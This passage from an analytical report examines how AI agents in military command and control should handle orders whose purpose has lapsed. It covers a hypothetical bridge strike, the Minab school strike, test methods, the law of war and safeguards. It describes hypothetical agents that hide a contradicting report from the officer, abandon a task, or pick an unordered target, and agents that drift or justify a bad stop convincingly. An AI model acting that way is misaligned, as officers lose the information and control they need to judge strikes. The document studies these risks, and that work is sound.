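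It is much less clear whether the premise extends to software. Freedom to depart from orders comes with conditions, including demonstrated competence and trust built through shared experience. The Canadian Army defines command as authority vested in an individual member of the armed forces. The Forge's *Mission Command Unfinished Business* explains that in Australia, even human subordinates apply judgement to the commander's intent and to changing circumstances within a legal duty to follow lawful orders. An agent has no rank and no share in that legal responsibility, so it may have no authority to decide that an officer's order no longer serves its purpose.

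### Who interprets the order

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) draws on the worry about authority to argue against using some agents at all. The paper concerns language-model agents that combine sensor data and help manage a battle within the *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

Such agents are useful because they take initiative and interpret orders. They can read an order in ordinary language, divide it into smaller goals and reorder those goals as the situation changes. They can also decide when to ask a human for input and draw on memory of earlier events. Davidovic argues that each of these abilities moves a decision from a person to the agent. Dividing up a commander's order, for instance, means deciding what the commander meant. Memory makes the agent's choices harder to check, because an observer may be unable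 to tell whether an unexpected choice reflects extra information or a mistake.

As a modest minimum, Davidovic requires human judgement to be a key part of the explanation of what happened. Suppose a prosecutor charges an innocent person because a police officer left the alibi out of the file. The prosecutor made the decision, but the police officer's omission is the main explanation for it. Similarly, if a military officer approves a strike on the bridge after the agent has filtered out the ford report, the agent's filtering explains the strike better than the officer's approval does.

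One objection is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent which keeps revising its goals and memory can change so much that those early decisions explain little of what it does. Another objection is that people can supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow so many decisions in real time without a second AI system, which would itself have to do some interpreting.

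The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often agents misread orders, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far these uses have progressed. The argument also counts against an agent that carries on. If a bridge agent reads the ford report, decides that it makes no difference and doesn't tell the officer about it, the agent has interpreted the order just as much as one that stops. In both cases the officer never gets to judge. Davidovic's reasoning is therefore a stronger case against failing to tell the officer than against stopping.

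An agent that reports still chooses what to report, so reporting alone doesn't fully answer Davidovic. One of Davidovic's proposals, to build parts of the control software that no language model interprets, could help. For example, the bridge agent's harness could forward every message about the column or a ceasefire to the officer, regardless of the agent's judgment. A fixed rule would miss some messages, such as one that mentions only "vehicles in the water by the old mill", but the agent couldn't decide to ignore the rule.

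### Pausing is different from choosing a new task

The objections so far have most force against an agent that acts on its own conclusion. "Stop" can mean several things, and some of them require much less authority than others:

| Response to the ford report | What the agent decides alone | Cost if the original purpose still stands |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and report the contradiction | That the officer should know | Some of the officer's time |
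| Hold the recommendation, leave the drones in place and report | That the strike can wait for an answer | A delay |
| Drop the task and release the drones | That the purpose has gone | Nobody is watching the bridge |
| Prepare a strike on the ford instead | What the commander would want next | A strike that nobody ordered, perhaps on friendly troops |

It is usually best for the agent to hold its recommendation and alert the officer. If the order was a feint, the drones are still where the enemy can see them. If the report that prompted the pause was false, the agent can resume within minutes. The officer, who remains responsible for what the agent does, decides whether the order stands. The argument for stopping therefore supports a pause much better than it supports abandoning the task, and it does not support choosing a new target.

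A useful report would tell the officer enough to decide: "You ordered a strike recommendation to stop the column crossing before 06:00. Northern scouts reported it across at 03:40, but I have not confirmed this. I am holding the recommendation and keeping both drones over the bridge. Do you still want the strike? May I send one drone to the ford?"

An agent can also ask too often. An officer who gets such a question every five minutes may start to answer "continue" without reading it. Approval would then be a formality, and the officer's judgement would again have little effect on what the agent does.

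### When a pause costs lives

Sometimes the agent can't get an answer in time. Let $p$ be the probability that the purpose has lapsed, $H$ the harm from going ahead if it has, and $D$ the harm from the delay if it hasn't. Pausing is the better choice when

$$pH > (1-p)D, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{D}{D+H}$$

Suppose a pointless strike on the bridge would do 200 units of harm. At 04:00 there is plenty of time, and a delay would do only 5 units of harm, so the agent should pause if the chance of a lapse is above 5/205, or about 2%. At 05:50 the officer is out of contact, patients are still in the town, and a delay could let the column through. If the delay would do 400 units of harm, the agent should pause only if the chance of a lapse is above 400/600, or about 67%.

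In the earlier calculation, one report from the ford left a 30% chance that the column would not use the bridge. If that is the chance that the order's purpose has lapsed, the agent should pause at 04:00 but send its recommendation at 05:50. After two independent reports the chance is 77%, so the agent should pause at either time. These figures are invented, and a real agent would know them only roughly. The civilians on the bridge increase $H$, and the law of war can require an attacker to cancel a strike regardless of the calculation.

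Pausing can be deadly even when the news of a ceasefire is true. Another agent, directing air defences over the hospital, might read that a ceasefire has begun and hold its interceptors while a rocket launched a minute earlier is still in the air. The ceasefire removed the reason for attacking the column, but the patients need protection as much as before. An instruction to pause all tasks on news of a ceasefire, though sensible for the bridge agent, could therefore kill patients if given to this one.

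The U.S. Army's advice to act when in doubt suits the air-defence agent better than the bridge agent. The advice is meant for opportunities that will pass, and for subordinates whose judgement the commander has come to trust. With an agent, the commander could settle the question in advance by adding a line to the order, such as "If anyone reports a crossing and you can't reach me, do not send the recommendation." The commander would then choose between the two risks before the pressure started, and rely less on the agent's interpretation at 05:50. Nobody can write such a line for every event, but loss of contact is easy to foresee.

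### Testing whether an agent stops for the right reason

An army would want to know how an agent handles such situations before relying on it. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether existing test methods could provide that assurance. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices but hold less well for agents.

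One assumption is that the objective stays fixed from the design of the test until the end of the run, and a lapsed purpose breaks it. If testers score the bridge agent on whether it delivers a complete strike recommendation by 06:00, an agent that ignores the ford report will pass and one that stops will fail. Simply rewarding agents for changing course would not fix this, because agents can also drift away from objectives that still hold. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of such drift but describe them as early and unstandardised. They consider telling drift from acceptable adaptation an open problem.

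A hypothetical system that coordinates several levels of command and reorders priorities as a campaign develops illustrates the difficulty. It may reorder them because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the resulting orders can look identical from outside. Lower levels then change their own tasks to match, which spreads the uncertainty through the force.

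The bridge agent could cause the same confusion. Suppose two agents withdraw their recommendation at 03:45, one because it has correctly inferred that the column is across the river, and the other because it has misread the intent as a wish to keep the bridge intact. The officer sees the same message from both and might trust them equally the next day, when the bridge does need to be hit.

To find out why an agent produced an output, Richard and colleagues suggest running it many times to learn how much its behaviour normally varies, keeping detailed logs, and replaying a recorded run with one thing changed. Replaying the bridge run without the ford report should distinguish the two agents, since the one that understood the report would keep drafting and the other would still withdraw. This would show what caused each agent to stop, but testers would still have to decide whether stopping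 was right.

The agent's own explanation of why it stopped is weaker evidence than a replay, because an agent that stopped for a bad reason could still write a convincing justification. Richard and colleagues cite a study of AI judges in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised false-positive rates by up to 90%.

Cancelling an order creates another problem when several agents share the work. A ceasefire message may reach the agent in charge while another agent continues to prepare strike options from its own copy of the old order. Richard and colleagues note that stale and updated memories can coexist without the system being able to tell which has authority. They want evidence that a correction reaches every part of the system that relies on the old information, and does so in time, because a correction that arrives everywhere by 06:00 can't stop a strike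 at 05:50.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge in their review that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They also acknowledge that they ran no tests of their own. They inferred how agents would strain existing methods, partly from civilian research that nobody has checked under command-and-control conditions.

The experiments on unused evidence, loops and replanning used coding problems, simulated houses, purchasing projects and puzzles rather than military operations. A military agent would probably run on similar models in a similar loop, so we can reasonably expect some of the same failures, though not necessarily at the same rates. Military orders state their purpose more explicitly than most software tasks do, which might help an agent notice when that purpose has lapsed. Enemy deception, secrecy and time pressure could make it harder. In the purchasing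 project, the client told the agent which steps were cancelled, while the ford report doesn't mention the order.

None of those experiments tested how an agent responds when the purpose of a military order lapses. A direct test could run the bridge scenario many times, varying whether the ford report is true or planted and whether the order includes its purpose. In some runs, the officer should also not answer. An agent that always stopped when it read about the ford would do well when the report was true, and only the runs with a planted report would show how easily an enemy could make it stop.

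## Consequences of carrying out an outdated military tasking

Armed forces have begun to use AI agents, some for work like the bridge agent's. If such an agent keeps following an outdated order, the harm depends mostly on what it was ordered to do and whether a person notices in time.

### Agents in military use

On 25 June 2026, the US Department of Defense announced Agent Network, a project that connects AI agents with military staff. According to the technology news site MeriTalk, the agents will analyse operational data, recommend courses of action and speed up work that people now coordinate by hand. The first uses involve military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The department wants commanders to receive new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

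Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Officially, agents supply options and people choose targets, so an outdated assumption would cause harm mostly when a person approved an agent's work without noticing the assumption.

US Army Cyber Command lets agents work directly in the Army's own network. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes a task force, set up in April, that has designed a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. The agents first practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, while people check their work and retrain them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". This is reassuring about drift, but it doesn't show that the agents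 would drop an outdated order, because an agent that keeps following an order after its purpose has lapsed hasn't strayed and may respect every limit on its behaviour.

None of these accounts describes an agent carrying out a tasking whose purpose had lapsed. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because armies keep much of this work secret and an agent that follows its order may not appear to have failed.

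### Harm by type of task

If an order covers only surveillance, the main loss is what the agent could have observed elsewhere. Between 03:40 and 06:00, the bridge agent's two drones spend a combined four hours and forty minutes of flying time watching a bridge that the column has already bypassed. Meanwhile, the column can drive towards the town, and the commander may not learn where it is until it arrives. An officer who sees both drones still over the bridge may even take that as a sign that the column hasn't crossed.

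A misleading recommendation does harm when somebody acts on it. The artillery may aim at the bridge and move ammunition for the strike, which would slow its response at the ford. Another headquarters may keep its troops away from the bridge until 06:00 because it expects a strike there. Both decisions are sensible responses to the recommendation, but each has to be undone separately if the recommendation is wrong.

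Cyber operations are harder to stop completely. Suppose a different agent has orders to disrupt the computers that schedule the column's fuel deliveries, and a ceasefire begins at 04:30. If the agent carries on, the other side sees an attack during a ceasefire, can't tell that nobody meant it to continue, and may retaliate or abandon the agreement. Even if the agent is halted, a program it has already installed to delete delivery records every hour will keep running. Removing that program would mean entering the enemy's network again during the ceasefire, which an officer would have to authorise.

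An attack can kill people, and no later correction can reverse that. It can also result from the earlier errors combined, such as when drones watch the wrong place, an agent bases a recommendation on the footage, and an officer approves it.

### How a polished recommendation can hide old information

By 05:00, the bridge agent's recommendation has exact coordinates, the correct format and clear prose. None of this depends on where the column is, so it gives the approving officer no evidence that the plan is current. Good presentation is somewhat better evidence when a human staff officer writes the document, because someone who has spent an hour on the map and talked to colleagues has probably heard about the ford. An agent can write an equally polished document without having checked anything since 03:30.

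A document's timestamp can also mislead. A recommendation from 05:00 looks recent even if its only sighting of the column is ninety minutes old. Showing when someone last confirmed each important fact would help, although the agent could still omit a crucial one.

Offering several options can also hide the problem. If the agent offers three ways to strike the bridge, the officer may carefully compare their risks and pick the best without questioning the assumption they share, that the column will use the bridge.

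Adding reviewers helps less than it seems. Suppose three reviewers each have a 40% chance of missing an outdated assumption. If they check independently, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.4^3 = 0.064$$

or about 6%. But if they all read the same file and the file omits the ford report, they could all miss it every time. Reviewers may also check less carefully when they think someone else has already checked. The New York Times (2026) recalls a case from the Kosovo war in 1999, when the CIA used old maps and wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. It was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three people.

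### The school in Minab

A similar error appears to have caused far more deaths in 2026. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to the Times, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. CNN's sources gave a similar account in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore).

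Counts of the dead differ. Iranian officials reported at least 175, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor in Minab put the toll at 156, including 120 pupils, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and later ones show a sports field and painted walls. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of what followed.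 Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described an accumulation of small failures instead of one catastrophic decision.

Commanders also reportedly received warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts a July CNN report that the military's target-development software contained alerts about old intelligence. Common Dreams, also summarising CNN's report, says senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites two sources who said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. These accounts are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published its own.

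The schedule left little time for checking. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

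There seem to have been two different failures. The analyst's note never reached the people who approved the target, and senior commanders reportedly did receive the warnings but went ahead anyway. A warning that information is old is a reason to check a building before firing a missile at it, even though it doesn't prove that the building has become a school. Unlike in cases where a plan's purpose has lapsed, the aim of weakening the Revolutionary Guard's navy still stood, but the belief that this building belonged to the navy was outdated.

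The full investigation was still unpublished in the latest accounts. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress, but Central Command held on to it. By early July, the Pentagon hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. One US official told CNN that the investigation was supposed to replace this review. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. They hadn't made a final decision on timing, and Congress was considering bills to force the report's release.

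### What is known about the role of AI

Central Command prepared its targets with Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. During planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The US version ran partly on Anthropic's language model Claude. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven and Claude together could also read damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes.

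In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was a more likely explanation. A former senior defence official warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the United States had spent decades compiling targets in Iran.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later described a larger role for AI. They said that the site entered Maven with its old military classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but they didn't know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame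 for the strike.

These accounts can both be right. People and poorly connected databases could have produced the false classification, and misplaced trust in Maven could have made it less likely that anyone would correct it. The public accounts don't establish whether a language model processed the Minab entry, whether any AI system received evidence that the building was a school, or whether the staff would have checked the site if they had trusted Maven less. Minab is therefore not a known case of an AI agent persisting with an outdated plan. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people expected software to perform a check that it didn't perform.

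### When the law requires an attack to stop

Article 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions limits which objects an army may attack. An object must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building that met this test in 2013 may therefore fail it in 2026.

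Article 57(2)(b) requires an army to cancel or suspend a planned or ongoing attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection. The army must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

The treaty binds only states that have joined it. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. But states can also have duties under customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as legally required. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relies on customary law to argue that attackers in this war must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that a target isn't military.

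The word "apparent" is hard to apply when an agent reads the reports. These legal duties fall on states and people, so software can't take them over. If footage of civilians on the bridge reaches the agent but not the officer, someone could argue that the duty to cancel hasn't arisen because nothing has become apparent to the officer. But the duty to verify still applies, and an army that lets an agent decide which reports its officers see would have trouble showing that it had done everything feasible.

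In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school in Minab was a military objective (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission said that this failure "went beyond mere negligence" and that US forces had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. It classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission isn't a court, and its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

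A lapsed purpose doesn't by itself make an attack unlawful, because these rules depend on the target and the expected effects rather than on the reason in the order. Variations on the bridge case separate the two:

| Situation at 05:00 | Has the order's purpose lapsed? | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The column is across the river, but its fuel lorries will need the bridge | Yes | A strike on the bridge may still be lawful |
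| The column is across, and neither side has any further military use for the bridge | Yes | A strike is unlawful, because the bridge is no longer a military objective |
| A ceasefire has begun, and the column is waiting at the bridge | Yes | The tanks are still military objectives, but a strike breaks the ceasefire |
| The column is approaching, and a nearby building on the target list is now a school | No | Attacking the school is unlawful |

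The last row resembles Minab, where the campaign still had its purpose but one target was wrong.

An attack can also become unlawful because the attacker would now gain less from it. A risk to civilians that might not be excessive if a strike would stop an armoured column could be excessive if the strike would only delay a few lorries. An officer who learns at 03:40 that the column has crossed should therefore reassess whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, even if the bridge is still a lawful target and no more people have walked onto it.

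### Time limits in US weapons policy

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon system to complete its engagements within a period and area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose an operator launches a drone to find and attack tanks near the bridge on its own until 06:00. Under the 2023 rule, the drone couldn't simply continue after that time. But if the two sides agreed to a ceasefire at 04:30, the time limit would still allow it to attack for another ninety minutes. To prevent this, the operator would have to recall the drone, or it would have to be designed to stop when it received news of the ceasefire.

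The directive also applies only to weapons. It excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover the agent disrupting fuel deliveries. It probably wouldn't cover the bridge agent either, because that agent drafts recommendations and can't fire weapons. Its recommendations could still lead to a strike if a person approved one, but the directive doesn't limit how old the information behind that approval may be.

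### Safeguards and their costs

An order can include an expiry time. If the bridge order expires at 04:30 unless an officer renews it, the agent can follow a stale order for at most 50 minutes after the column crosses, compared with 140 minutes if the order runs until 06:00. Shorter periods reduce the delay further but take up more of the officer's time. With an expiry every 15 minutes, an order lasting from 03:00 to 06:00 needs 11 renewals, and the officer may start to approve them out of habit.

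An order can also expire while it is still needed. If jamming blocks a renewal while the column is still approaching, the drones might leave too early. What happens at expiry should therefore depend on the task. A strike recommendation can safely go on hold, but air defence over a hospital should continue until someone with authority cancels it.

The order to strike Minab was new but the information about the building was old, so an expiry time on the order wouldn't have prevented the strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites The New York Times, the imagery was seven years old. An expiry date on target information would have addressed the problem more directly, but commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that had much the same function, so a lot depends on how easily someone can override the date. A block that lifts only after a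 named officer gives a written reason would be harder to bypass than a warning, and it would record who overrode the date. It would also slow an army down in the opening hours of a war, when commanders would be most tempted to remove it.

Another safeguard is to list in the order the conditions that cancel it. An officer might write, "Stop if two independent sources place the column north of the river, or if headquarters announces a ceasefire." The officer has then worked out in advance what such news would mean, so the agent only has to recognise it. However, the list covers only events the officer foresaw, and an enemy who learns the conditions can try to trigger them. Requiring two sources makes this harder to fake, but the agent will carry on for longer when the first report is true. A single report may well be a false alarm, so waiting for the second can be reasonable if little happens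 in the meantime.

Cancellation conditions work only if the relevant information reaches the agent. An instruction to drop any target that had become civilian wouldn't have helped at Minab unless someone had connected the 2019 note to the target database. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Linking them would take time and money, and mistaken notes could then cause valid targets to be removed.

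Before an irreversible step, a person can also recheck the target against current evidence. They should look at recent images or reports directly, because an agent's summary may leave out what has changed. At Minab, recent images would have shown the school's painted walls and sports field.

The checks mainly require staff time. If each takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets need about 167 hours of work, or 21 people each working an eight-hour shift. If each takes an hour, the same job needs 125 people. The one remaining member of Central Command's civilian-harm team would have needed a week without sleep to do even the ten-minute checks. Based on these invented durations, a large military could probably staff such checks if it planned for them. Confirmation becomes much harder when a target is moving or communications fail, and then waiting may do more harm than a mistake would.

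Software could do some of this checking. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. They have reportedly caught some anomalies, but there are no public figures on how many they miss or how often they flag a valid target. Staff may also come to depend on these functions, as some reportedly depended on Maven before the strike, and a person who checks only what the software flags isn't confirming targets independently.

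Armies will be tempted to drop human checks as agents prove reliable. Eubank said that Army Cyber Command plans to reduce its guardrails gradually as its agents learn. But a good record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will handle lapsed orders, because it may rarely encounter one. If one order in 200 lapses while the agent is carrying it out, there is a 61% chance that none of its first 100 orders will lapse. The command would need to test the agent on deliberately outdated orders before removing a human check.
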